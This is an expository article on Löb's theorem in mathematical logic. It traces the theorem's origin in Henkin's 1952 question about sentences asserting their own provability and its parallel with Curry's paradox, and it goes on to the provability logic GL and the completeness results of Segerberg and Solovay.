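# Löb's theorem as the provability version of Curry's paradox

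## Sentences about their own provability, and Henkin's question (1931–1954)

In mathematical logic, Löb's theorem concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that if a theory of arithmetic proves the sentence "if A is provable, then A", it already proves A. His proof closely parallels Curry's paradox, in which reasoning about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" seems to establish any A. When "provable" replaces "true", the same steps lead to a theorem rather than an absurdity.

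The problem in Löb's title dates from 1952 and concerns a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Stating it requires two devices that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, one for turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers and one for building sentences that refer to themselves.

### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a computer could check whether a list of formulas is a correct proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include induction for every property that its language can express. Below, T is Peano arithmetic or any other consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list and which has enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

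Peano arithmetic can name numbers but not formulas, so Gödel assigned each formula a number, called its code. In a simplified version of his scheme, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of successive primes turns the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives each proof a code too. The notation ⟨A⟩ stands for the numeral for the code of A.

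Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers x and y, T can prove or refute Prf(x, y). Adding "there is an x such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate, Prov(y). □A is short for Prov(⟨A⟩), which means that some number codes a proof of A.

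That quantifier matters. If A has a proof, a search will find it and T can verify the find. If A has none, the search never ends, and T may be unable to prove ¬□A. Logicians mark the difference with a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains: Prov only *weakly represents* provability. T proves □A exactly when it proves A, but it need not refute □A when A is unprovable. (Even this much assumes that T proves no false statements of the simple form "there is a number such that…", an assumption that Peano arithmetic meets.)

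Nearly everything that follows rests on three properties of □, the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A→B)→(□A→□B).
- **D3.** T proves □A→□□A.

D1 holds because a proof of A has a code, and T proves by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. D2 holds because writing a proof of A→B and a proof of A one after the other, then adding B as the last line, gives a proof of B, and this operation on codes can be described in T. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, where T proves that if A has a proof, then □A has one as well. D3 takes the most work to verify because it requires a general proof in T about calculations that D1 involves only one at a time. According to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced D2 and Löb introduced D3, while D1 holds automatically for every provability predicate.

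D1 is a rule about theorems and is different from the sentence A→□A. T does not prove that sentence for every A, because many sentences may be true without being provable in T.

### The diagonal lemma

The other device is the diagonal lemma. For every formula φ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D↔φ(⟨D⟩). Such a D is called a *fixed point* of φ. It is equivalent to the statement that D has the property φ expresses.

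The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full proof, which depends on substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the function that takes the code m of a formula with one free variable, replaces the variable with the numeral for n, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. This operation is mechanical, so T has a formula S(x, y, z) for "z = sub(x, y)".

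1. Given φ, let B(x) be the formula ∃z[S(x, x, z) ∧ φ(z)]. In words: take the formula with code x, put the numeral for x into it, and the sentence that comes out has the property φ.
2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call it k.
3. Let D be B(k), the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into B(x).
4. The code of D is therefore sub(k, k). T can do this calculation, and it proves that ⟨D⟩ is the one and only z for which S(k, k, z) holds.
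5. But D just is ∃z[S(k, k, z) ∧ φ(z)]. Since the only candidate for z is ⟨D⟩, T proves D↔φ(⟨D⟩).

D contains k, the code of a different formula, and instructions for computing the code of D from k. Under the usual numberings, D cannot contain its own code.

Each step is elementary, but the proof as a whole is known for being hard to understand. In *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, Serény quotes a logician who knows nobody with "a fully satisfying understanding of why the Self-referential Lemma works".

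The lemma was also slow to appear in print. According to Smoryński's *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981), Gödel produced one particular fixed point in 1931, Barkley Rosser stated the lemma for sentences in 1939, and Richard Montague gave the fully general version, for formulas with further variables, only in 1962. Several standard textbooks still left it out. Smoryński's "pet theory" was that logicians held back out of "diffidence in the face of philosophical issues"; he also blamed the rise of the theory of computable functions, which drew attention away from the linguistic side of Gödel's work. His chronology omits Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), although later writers, on whom *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) draws, call the result the diagonal lemma of Gödel and Carnap.

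### Gödel's sentence

Gödel's own fixed point comes from the formula "x is not provable". The lemma supplies a sentence G such that T proves G↔¬□G.

Suppose T proved G. By D1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, so T would be inconsistent. Hence T does not prove G. If T proves no false existence statements, it does not prove ¬G either, because a proof of ¬G would yield a proof of □G, the false statement that a proof of G exists. G is then *independent* of T, neither provable nor refutable, which is the first incompleteness theorem for T.

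Much of this argument can be formalized in T. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T. Since T proves G→¬□G, conditions D1 and D2 give □G→□¬□G, and D3 gives □G→□□G. Together these give □G→□⊥, because □G and ¬□G imply ⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥→¬□G, and since T also proves ¬□G→G, it proves ¬□⊥→G. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Hence no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

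The converse, G→¬□⊥, is easy, because if T proves a contradiction, it proves everything, including G. Every fixed point of "not provable" is therefore equivalent in T to the consistency of T. Smoryński took this to justify the habit of speaking of *the* sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

### Henkin's question

In June 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed a problem by the American logician Leon Henkin. Textbooks usually present the problem as whether the sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Dropping the negation from Gödel's construction gives such a sentence. Logicians now call H a Henkin sentence if T proves H↔□H.

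Henkin's wording was different, and Halbach and Visser (2014) examine it closely in *The Henkin Sentence*. He considered a formula with the code number q "which expresses the proposition that the formula with Gödel number q is provable", and he asked whether this formula is provable or independent. He did not mention self-reference, although Gödel had done so when describing his own sentence in 1931. He also did not ask about arbitrary fixed points, for some of which the question is trivial. The sentence 0 = 0, for example, is obviously provable, and it is a fixed point of "provable" because T proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0) and hence their equivalence.

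He also left out a third possibility, that T refutes the sentence. Halbach and Visser suspect that he had already excluded it. If T proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H. But T proves □⊥→□H, again because a contradiction implies everything. T would therefore prove ¬□⊥, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

Neither of the two remaining answers seems better supported than the other. Assuming that T proves G leads straight to a contradiction, but assuming that T proves H does not. If T proves H, then □H is true, and so H is true. If T does not prove H, then □H is false, so H is false, and T is right not to prove it. Neither line of reasoning reaches a contradiction. H resembles the "truth-teller", the sentence "this sentence is true", which can be called true or false equally well.

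The answer to Henkin's question might also have depended on how his sentence was constructed. Turning his description into an actual sentence requires choosing a numbering, a formula for provability, and a method of making the sentence refer to itself. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, describe how the behaviour of supposedly self-referential sentences can vary with each of these choices. For example, arithmetic can define truth for certain restricted classes of sentences, and whether the corresponding truth-teller is provable, refutable or independent depends on such details. In 1952 nobody had grounds to expect that provability would be different.

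### Kreisel's two examples

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to "express" provability. For him, a formula P(x) expressed provability in T if, for every sentence A, T proves P(⟨A⟩) if and only if T proves A. This is weak representation again, and the ordinary predicate Prov meets the condition. Kreisel pointed out that other formulas meet it too, and that some of their Henkin sentences are provable while others are not. Henkin suggested simpler versions of Kreisel's two examples, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes.

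Both versions use a slightly stronger form of the diagonal lemma. If the language has symbols for functions such as sub, then for any φ(x) there is a term t, a compound name for a number, such that T proves t = ⟨φ(t)⟩. The sentence φ(t) then contains a name of itself.

For the provable example, choose t so that it names the sentence "t = t or t is provable", and define

P⁺(x): x = t ∨ Prov(x).

P⁺(t) is that sentence, so it ascribes P⁺ to itself. T proves it because t = t is a truth of logic. P⁺ still picks out exactly the provable sentences. For any sentence A other than P⁺(t), T proves ⟨A⟩ ≠ t, so the added clause is false of A and P⁺ agrees with Prov. The clause adds only P⁺(t), which is provable.

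The refutable example works by subtraction. Choose a term u that names the sentence "u ≠ u and u is provable", and define

P⁻(x): x ≠ u ∧ Prov(x).

P⁻(u) is the sentence that u names, and T refutes it because it implies the contradiction u ≠ u. P⁻ again agrees with Prov on every other sentence. Since a consistent T does not prove P⁻(u), P⁻ still holds of every provable sentence.

By Kreisel's condition, then, both formulas express provability; one has a provable Henkin sentence and the other a refutable one.

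### What is wrong with the refutable sentence

One may be suspicious of how Kreisel's sentence refers to itself. Craig Smoryński observed in 1991 that Kreisel chose the term first and then defined the predicate to fit it, instead of applying the usual diagonal construction to a given predicate. The usual construction applied to P⁻ gives a different term s. Since s ≠ u, T proves P⁻(s) equivalent to Prov(s), so P⁻(s) is a Henkin sentence for the ordinary predicate and is provable by Löb's later theorem. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, concludes that Kreisel's summary was incomplete because the answer also depends on how one obtains the self-reference.

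Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, turn this suspicion into two precise constraints. One is *uniformity*, which requires a method of finding self-referential terms to treat all formulas alike and to use only basic operations, such as substituting, naming an expression, and applying connectives or function symbols. Gödel's method is uniform, but Kreisel's is not, because it uses a term already in the formula.

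A contrived numbering can get around the uniformity requirement. Suppose d is a function symbol for a uniform diagonal construction, and reserve the code 0 for the formula "x ≠ d(0) and x is provable". For this formula, the construction produces the term d(0), which the formula already contains. So Grabmayr and colleagues also require naming to be *well-founded*, meaning that a chain of expressions, each containing a name of the next, can neither loop nor continue forever. Quotation marks satisfy this, because a quotation is always longer than what it quotes, and so do the usual numberings with ordinary numerals. Together the constraints exclude Kreisel's refutable sentence and its close relatives.

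Requiring a uniform construction and well-founded naming does not exclude every refutable Henkin sentence. Grabmayr and colleagues show this with their own example, the formula "f(x) ≠ 0 and x is provable", where f returns 0 for the code of this formula's own Henkin sentence and leaves every other number unchanged. The Henkin sentence meets both requirements but is still refutable because of how f is defined. Only a restriction on the predicate itself could exclude it.

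Henkin had objected to the predicate from the start, in his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper. He granted that P⁺ holds of exactly the provable sentences, but argued that it expresses something else, namely that a sentence either has a proof or is one particular sentence named in advance. He held that anyone who wants to express provability directly should say that there is a proof. He wanted an axiomatic theory of what formulas express to support this view, but Halbach and Visser remark that no such theory ever appeared.

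For P⁻, at least, one can now replace the appeal to meaning with a proof that P⁻ violates D2. Let K be its refutable Henkin sentence. T proves ⊥→K, so it proves P⁻(⟨⊥→K⟩). If D2 held for P⁻, T would also prove P⁻(⟨⊥⟩)→P⁻(⟨K⟩). But T refutes P⁻(⟨K⟩), so it would refute P⁻(⟨⊥⟩), which is equivalent to □⊥, and T would have proved its own consistency. Intuitively, the fault is that an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including K, but P⁻ excludes K even if T is inconsistent.

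P⁺ does not have this defect, because the sentence it adds is provable. T proves that this sentence is provable, and so proves P⁺(x)↔Prov(x). Henkin's complaint about meaning applies to both formulas, but the derivability conditions reject only the one with the refutable sentence. The conditions also fail to capture the meaning of "provable", since Halbach and Visser point out that even the formula x = x satisfies all three.

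Rosser predicates also show why the derivability conditions matter. A sentence satisfies a Rosser predicate if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, these are exactly the provable sentences, yet Peano arithmetic proves the consistency statement built from the predicate. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3. By the second incompleteness theorem, none can satisfy D1, D2 and D3 together.

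Kreisel seems to have changed his mind. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, reports that Kreisel came to demand that a theory be able to verify conditions of this kind before one may speak of a provability predicate. Visser thinks this demand is too strong, and he speculates that Kreisel made it in reaction to his own misstep of 1953.

In 1954 the conditions were not yet available in this form. Henkin ended his review by pointing out that Kreisel's methods did not show what happens with the standard formula, "there is an x that codes a proof of y". Löb quoted Henkin's problem at the start of his paper, noted that Kreisel had left this case open, and proved that the sentence is provable in this case.

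## Curry's paradox and Löb's proof, step by step (1942–1955)

Löb's proof has the same form as an argument that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Curry wanted to show that certain systems of logic, including one of his own, prove every statement. His argument concerned functions and properties. The version about truth, which matches Löb's proof most closely, came later.

### What Curry showed

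In *The Inconsistency of Certain Formal Logics*, Curry used "inconsistency" to mean what logicians now call *triviality*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox*. A trivial system proves every sentence in its language. His targets were Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and his own combinatory logic, two general theories of applying functions to things. The encyclopedia's *Curry on Curry's Paradox* explains that both had a term for every function one can define informally, including functions that apply a thing to itself.

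Curry's argument is easiest to follow in terms of properties. Suppose that for every condition there is a property that applies to exactly the things meeting it. Bertrand Russell's paradox uses the property of not applying to itself, which applies to itself if and only if it does not. Curry replaced the negation with a conditional. Choose any sentence A, and let h be the property that applies to x just when *if x applies to itself, then A*. When x is h, this means that "h applies to h" is equivalent to "if h applies to h, then A". A follows from this equivalence in a few steps of ordinary logic, whatever A is.

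Curry also sketched a construction that uses names and the properties they stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) treats it as a forerunner of the version about truth. Curry credited his "central idea" to Rudolf Carnap, although Carnap's book contains nothing like Curry's proof. He may have had in mind Carnap's general form of the diagonal lemma, which extends Gödel's construction from "unprovable" to every expressible property. That generality might have suggested trying the construction with "if" instead of "not".

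Curry did not want to ban the expressions that cause the paradox. He held that they have a meaning but do not stand for propositions, so the laws of logic do not apply to them.

### The version about truth

Let Tr⟨A⟩ mean that the sentence A is true. The *T-schema* consists of all sentences of the form "Tr⟨A⟩ if and only if A". For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which is hard to dispute.

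The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a chapter of a free logic textbook, introduces Löb's proof with "a clever proof that Santa Claus exists". Let A be "Santa Claus exists" and C be "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", so that C is the conditional Tr⟨C⟩→A.

1. Suppose that C is true, that is, Tr⟨C⟩.
2. By the T-schema, C.
3. C is the conditional, so Tr⟨C⟩→A.
4. From 1 and 3, A.
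5. Steps 1–4 derive A from the supposition Tr⟨C⟩. Without any supposition, then, Tr⟨C⟩→A.
6. This conditional is C itself. So C.
7. By the T-schema, in the other direction, Tr⟨C⟩.
8. From 5 and 7, A. Santa Claus exists.

Apart from the T-schema and the self-reference, the argument needs only two rules for "if". Steps 4 and 8 use modus ponens, which leads from "if X, then Y" and X to Y. Step 5 uses conditional proof, which lets one assert "if X, then Y" after deriving Y from X.

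No step uses negation. The liar paradox, about the sentence "this sentence is not true", first yields a contradiction and then needs the further principle that a contradiction implies everything. Curry's reasoning reaches the arbitrary sentence directly. Löb remarked that it could therefore test the consistency of formal systems with no symbol for negation. (Many textbooks define "if X, then Y" as "not X, or Y", and in their languages negation does enter through the definition. The derivation still uses no rule of inference for it.)

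The argument needs only part of the T-schema. Step 2 moves from Tr⟨C⟩ to C under a supposition, so it needs the conditional Tr⟨C⟩→C. Step 7 moves from C to Tr⟨C⟩ only after C has been proved, so a rule that applies only to theorems would be enough. Provability obeys such a rule, D1: if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. But T may not prove the counterpart of the conditional in step 2, "if this sentence is provable, then it holds".

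### Löb's theorem and its proof

For a particular sentence A, call □A→A the *reflection instance* for A. If T proves A, it trivially proves □A→A as well, because a conditional follows from its consequent. Löb's theorem is the converse:

**If T proves □A→A, then T proves A.**

Löb's theorem is surprising because Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so every reflection instance, "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A", is true. Yet Peano arithmetic can prove the instance for a particular A only when it can prove A itself. Suppose mathematicians prove in Peano arithmetic that some arithmetical conjecture is true if it is provable there. By Löb's theorem, this seemingly modest result guarantees that Peano arithmetic also proves the conjecture.

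The proof replaces "true" with "provable" in Curry's sentence. Applying the diagonal lemma to "if x is provable, then A" gives a sentence L such that T proves L↔(□L→A).

Löb first observed that if T proves L, then it also proves A, because it proves □L by D1 and L implies □L→A. He then noticed that T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L→□A. Combining this with the hypothesis □A→A, he got □L→A. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by the first observation it proves A.

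In full, assuming that T proves □A→A, it also proves each of these lines:

1. L↔(□L→A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L→(□L→A), from 1.
3. □(L→(□L→A)), from 2 by D1.
4. □L→□(□L→A), from 3 by D2.
5. □L→(□□L→□A), from 4 by D2 again.
6. □L→□□L, by D3.
7. □L→(□L→□A), from 5 and 6.
8. □L→□A, from 7, since the assumption □L need not be stated twice.
9. □L→A, from 8 and the hypothesis □A→A.
10. L, from 9 and 1.
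11. □L, from 10 by D1.
12. A, from 9 and 11.

Löb's own version is a little shorter. He used a function symbol for substitution, so his L is the conditional □L→A itself, not just equivalent to it. This makes □(□L→A) another way of writing □L, so he could skip lines 2–4.

### The two arguments side by side

In an essay in Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest writes both arguments in a common notation to show their shared structure. To make them match, one can replace the supposition in steps 1–5 of the Santa Claus argument with the rule of *contraction*, which derives X→Y from X→(X→Y). Line 8 of Löb's proof uses the same rule.

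| Curry's argument | What it rests on | Löb's proof | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C↔(Tr⟨C⟩→A) | Self-reference | L↔(□L→A) | Diagonal lemma |
| Tr⟨C⟩→(Tr⟨C⟩→A) | T-schema, from Tr⟨C⟩ to C | □L→(□L→□A) | D1, D2 and D3 |
| Tr⟨C⟩→A | Contraction | □L→□A | Contraction |
| No corresponding step | – | □L→A | Hypothesis □A→A |
| C | Definition of C | L | Definition of L |
| Tr⟨C⟩ | T-schema, from C to Tr⟨C⟩ | □L | D1 |
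| A | Modus ponens | A | Modus ponens |

The arguments diverge in the second row. Curry passes from "C is true" to C and can then use what C says. Löb cannot pass from □L to L, because □L→L is itself a reflection instance and T is not assumed to prove it. He therefore reasons about what is provable: if L is provable, then □L→A and □L are provable too, and therefore so is A. This gives him □A where Curry has A. To get from □A to A, he needs the reflection instance □A→A for the sentence he wants to prove, which the theorem's hypothesis supplies.

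Both arguments use an assumption twice. In the Santa Claus argument, the supposition that C is true first yields the conditional Tr⟨C⟩→A and then serves as its antecedent. In Löb's proof, □L yields both □(□L→A) and □□L, and deriving □A requires both. A logic without contraction, the rule that lets an assumption be used more than once, would stop both arguments at the third row of the table, and some philosophers want to give up contraction to block Curry's argument.

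### Henkin's answer and Gödel's theorem

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If T proves H↔□H, then it proves □H→H, the reflection instance for H, so by the theorem T proves H. Reasoning about H alone had left the question open. Löb's proof settles it by using a second sentence, L, which T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then H".

The answer holds for every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, however the sentence is constructed. Löb also did not have to settle which formulas really express provability, the question that had divided Henkin and Kreisel. As Halbach and Visser point out, Kreisel's claim that the answer varies required every formula that met his criterion to really express provability. Löb needed only conditions that all formulas expressing provability meet. If some other formulas meet them too, the theorem also applies to those.

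The second incompleteness theorem also follows when A is ⊥. The reflection instance □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to the consistency statement ¬□⊥. If T proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove ⊥, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel had used this connection in the opposite direction in 1933. Halbach and Visser quote his remark that "provable in a certain formal system" cannot obey the law that □A→A is always provable, because the instance for 0 ≠ 0 would amount to a proof of consistency. Gödel thus identified one instance of □A→A that a consistent theory T cannot prove, and Löb's theorem shows that the unprovable instances are exactly those where T does not prove A.

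It follows that a theory that proved all its own reflection instances would prove every sentence. This can also be proved directly. Suppose that T proves □L→L. Together with L→(□L→A), this gives □L→(□L→A), and contraction gives □L→A. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, then □L by D1, and finally A. This is Curry's argument with □ in place of Tr. It does not use D2 or D3, which Löb needed only because he did not have the step from □L to L.

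A consistent theory can still prove the reflection instances of a weaker one. Adding every sentence □A→A to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, with □ still meaning "provable in Peano arithmetic", produces no contradiction, because all the new axioms are true. But the enlarged theory has additional proofs that □ does not describe, and Löb's theorem applies again to the enlarged theory's own notion of provability.

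### A common misreading

By Löb's theorem, if □A→A is provable, then A is provable. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an online introduction, includes a puzzle based on misreading the theorem as the single formula (□A→A)→A. This formula is equivalent to ¬□A→A, which means that every sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, the formula would imply that 2 = 1.

Peano arithmetic does not prove every instance of (□A→A)→A. One counterexample takes A to be 0 = 1, written ⊥. Peano arithmetic does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false and □⊥→⊥ is true. Since ⊥ is false, (□⊥→⊥)→⊥ has a true antecedent and a false consequent, so it is false. Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so it does not prove this instance.

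Löb's theorem assumes that T *proves* □A→A, which is more than assuming that □A→A is true. The difference matters at line 11 of the proof. If one merely supposes □A→A, lines 1–10 still derive L, but only under that supposition. D1 applies only to theorems, so it cannot then be used to derive □L.

T does prove □(□A→A)→□A, which resembles the mistaken formula. It means that if the reflection instance for A is provable, then so is A, which is Löb's theorem stated inside T.

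### Löb and his referee

Löb, a German-born logician then at the University of Leeds, submitted the paper in April 1954 and presented its substance in a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the four-page paper in June 1955.

Löb listed five conditions on the provability predicate where later authors list three. He took four of them from Hilbert and Bernays. The first two are D1 and D2. The third, which already follows from D1 and D2, is that if B is derivable from A, then T proves □A→□B. The fourth is that if T has a term for a computable function f, then T proves that whenever f(x) = 0, this fact is provable. The fifth condition is D3, which he derived from the others. □A means that a search through possible proofs succeeds, which can be expressed as f(x) = 0 for some x and a suitable f. The fourth condition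 then yields a proof of that fact, and hence □□A. The proof of the theorem needs only D1, D2 and D3.

According to a footnote in the paper, Löb originally applied his method only to Henkin's problem, and the referee suggested the more general formulation that became Löb's theorem. In another footnote, Löb credits the referee with the paradox at the end of the paper. There he takes any sentence A, considers the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A," and concludes in a few lines that every sentence is true.

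The journal did not name the referee. Many years later Albert Visser asked Kreisel who it was, and Kreisel answered that of course it must have been Henkin. Visser then asked Henkin, who confirmed it. So Henkin, who had posed the problem, also saw that its solution proved something much more general, and that the same reasoning, applied to truth instead of provability, produced a paradox.

Löb's paper does not mention Curry, although Curry's paper had appeared in the same journal. It is unclear whether Henkin had Curry's paper in mind. The philosopher Peter Geach independently published a truth version of the paradox in 1955 and noted its resemblance to "the Curry paradox in set theory", a form that Frederic Fitch had introduced in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geach and Löb were the first to show that principles about truth can produce the paradox without any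 assumptions about properties.

The logician Johan van Benthem later called the history of Löb's theorem a "strange anti-parallel" to that of Gödel's. Gödel had started from a familiar paradox about truth and found a theorem about provability, while Löb's paper went from such a theorem to a paradox about truth.

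## The modal logic of provability, and the accounts of Boolos and Smoryński (1955–1993 and after)

Löb's proof needs only the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, so logicians can study □ without most of arithmetic. The result is a *modal logic*, which adds an operator, traditionally read as "necessarily", to "and", "or", "not" and "if". Gödel suggested in 1933 that the operator could mean "provably", but logicians didn't pursue the idea seriously until the early 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem first appeared as a modal formula in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

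### The axioms of GL

The standard logic of provability is GL, short for Gödel–Löb. Its formulas consist of variables p, q, r and so on, which stand for sentences, together with the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. The axioms are all formulas of these forms:

- tautologies of ordinary propositional logic;
- □(A→B)→(□A→□B), which corresponds to D2;
- □(□A→A)→□A, known as Löb's axiom.

One rule is modus ponens. The other, *necessitation*, leads from a theorem A to □A, as D1 does.

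Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside T. To show that T proves it, one can apply Löb's theorem to the axiom itself, as Halbach and Visser explain. Let F be the sentence □(□A→A)→□A, and reason in T:

1. Suppose □F and □(□A→A).
2. By D3, □□(□A→A).
3. From □F and 2, by D2, □□A.
4. From □(□A→A) and 3, by D2, □A.
5. So □F implies that □(□A→A) implies □A. In other words, □F→F.

T has now proved the reflection instance for F, so by Löb's theorem it proves F.

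D3 is not on the list of axioms because the Dutch logician Dick de Jongh found a way to derive it. Let B be A∧□A. □B implies □A, so A and □B together imply B, which makes A→(□B→B) a theorem. Necessitation and D2 turn it into □A→□(□B→B), and Löb's axiom then gives □A→□B. B implies □A, so □B implies □□A, and therefore □A→□□A. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, call this derivation "a tedious puzzle". When they checked much of the theory of GL in the proof assistant Lean, they added D3 as an axiom instead.

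Adding □A→A to GL as an axiom would make it inconsistent. Necessitation applied to the instance □⊥→⊥ gives □(□⊥→⊥), Löb's axiom then gives □⊥, and □⊥→⊥ gives ⊥.

### The theorems of Segerberg and Solovay

A model for GL consists of *worlds*, some of which are accessible from others. Each variable is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. If no world is accessible from a given world, □A is true there for every A, including ⊥.

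Löb's axiom holds in such a model if seeing is transitive (a world sees whatever the worlds it sees can see) and no chain of worlds, each seeing the next, goes on forever. Suppose that □A is false at w. Then w sees some world where A is false. Because chains end, following a chain of such worlds as far as possible leads to a last one, v, which sees only worlds where A is true. At v, □A is true and A is false, so □A→A is false. By transitivity w sees v, so □(□A→A) is false at w. Hence whenever □(□A→A) is true at a world, so is □A.

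In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL is complete, meaning that it proves every formula that is true at all worlds of all finite, transitive models in which no world is accessible from itself. He did not know of the connection with arithmetic. De Jongh and Saul Kripke found the same result independently. It gives a mechanical test for theorems of GL, since a computer can search the finitely many models up to a certain size for a counterexample. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) describes a procedure whose memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

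Replacing a modal formula's variables with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in T turns the formula into an arithmetical sentence. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a modal formula exactly when T proves every sentence obtained from it in this way. One direction is easy because T satisfies GL's axioms and rules. For the other, if GL does not prove the formula, then by Segerberg's theorem the formula is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds. Solovay used self-reference to construct arithmetical sentences that simulate this tree, and from them he obtained an instance of the formula that T does not prove.

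Solovay's theorem can turn small models into incompleteness results. If a world sees two others, and p is true at only one of them, then □p∨□¬p is false at the first world, so GL does not prove it. By Solovay's theorem, there is then an arithmetical sentence S such that T does not prove that S or ¬S is provable in T. T can neither prove nor refute S, because by D1 a proof of either S or ¬S would give a proof of that disjunction.

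The theorem holds if T, like Peano arithmetic, proves no false statement of the simple form "there is a number such that…", but it can fail otherwise. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a theory that is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but proves □⊥, which GL does not. Saitou and Noguchi verified a more general result by Albert Visser that covers such cases. If T proves ⊥ preceded by some number of boxes, its provability logic is GL plus the provable formula of this kind with the fewest boxes. Otherwise it is GL.

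Solovay also identified the modal formulas whose arithmetical instances are all *true*, assuming that T proves only truths. They are the theorems of the logic S, which adds □A→A for every A to the theorems of GL but drops the necessitation rule. S can therefore contain □⊥→⊥ without containing □(□⊥→⊥), so the derivation of ⊥ given above is blocked.

Saitou and Noguchi completed their Lean proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025, and they know of no earlier computer-checked proof. They also proved Löb's theorem, which others had already verified in the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq. They first derived it for any predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 in a theory with fixed points, then constructed the standard provability predicate and showed that it meets these conditions. The argument that resembles Curry's appears only in the first step, which is a short manipulation of □. Almost all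 the work went into the second step, which requires formalizing proofs in arithmetic within arithmetic itself.

### Solving self-referential equations

The diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence equivalent to its own provability, but it does not show what else the sentence is equivalent to. The fixed-point theorem does this for sentences describable in GL. Let B(p) be a modal formula in which p occurs only inside the scope of □. Then there is a formula D, containing only variables of B(p) other than p, such that GL proves D↔B(D). GL also proves any two such formulas equivalent. De Jongh proved the theorem in 1974 but did not publish it, and Giovanni Sambin published a proof in 1976. Claudio Bernardi independently proved the uniqueness part.

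The restriction on p matters. Without it, the theorem would have to cover p↔¬p, which has no solution, and p↔p, which every sentence solves.

Three equations cover the sentences of Henkin, Gödel and Löb. Here ⊤ stands for any tautology.

| Equation | Solution | Meaning in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| p↔□p | ⊤ | Henkin's sentence is equivalent to 0 = 0 |
| p↔¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of T |
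| p↔(□p→q) | □q→q | Löb's sentence for A is equivalent to the reflection instance for A |

The first solution is correct because GL proves ⊤ and, by necessitation, □⊤. For the second, GL must prove that □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are equivalent. □⊥ implies □¬□⊥ because a contradiction implies everything. The converse is Löb's axiom for ⊥, since ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥→⊥.

To check the third, put □q→q in place of p. GL must then prove

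(□q→q)↔(□(□q→q)→q).

The two sides differ only in the formula before the last arrow, which is □q on the left and □(□q→q) on the right, so it is enough to show that these formulas are equivalent. Since q implies □q→q, the formula □q implies □(□q→q). The converse, □(□q→q)→□q, is Löb's axiom.

Löb's sentence L is thus equivalent in T to □A→A, the sentence that Löb's theorem assumes is provable in T, although in Löb's proof L looks like an ingenious device from outside the problem. When A is ⊥, L is also Gödel's sentence, because □L→⊥ is the same as ¬□L.

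According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fixed-point theorem shows, in essence, that self-reference is "not really necessary". This is true of the solutions, which contain no self-reference. But checking the second and third solutions requires Löb's axiom, and the proof that T satisfies this axiom uses a self-referential sentence.

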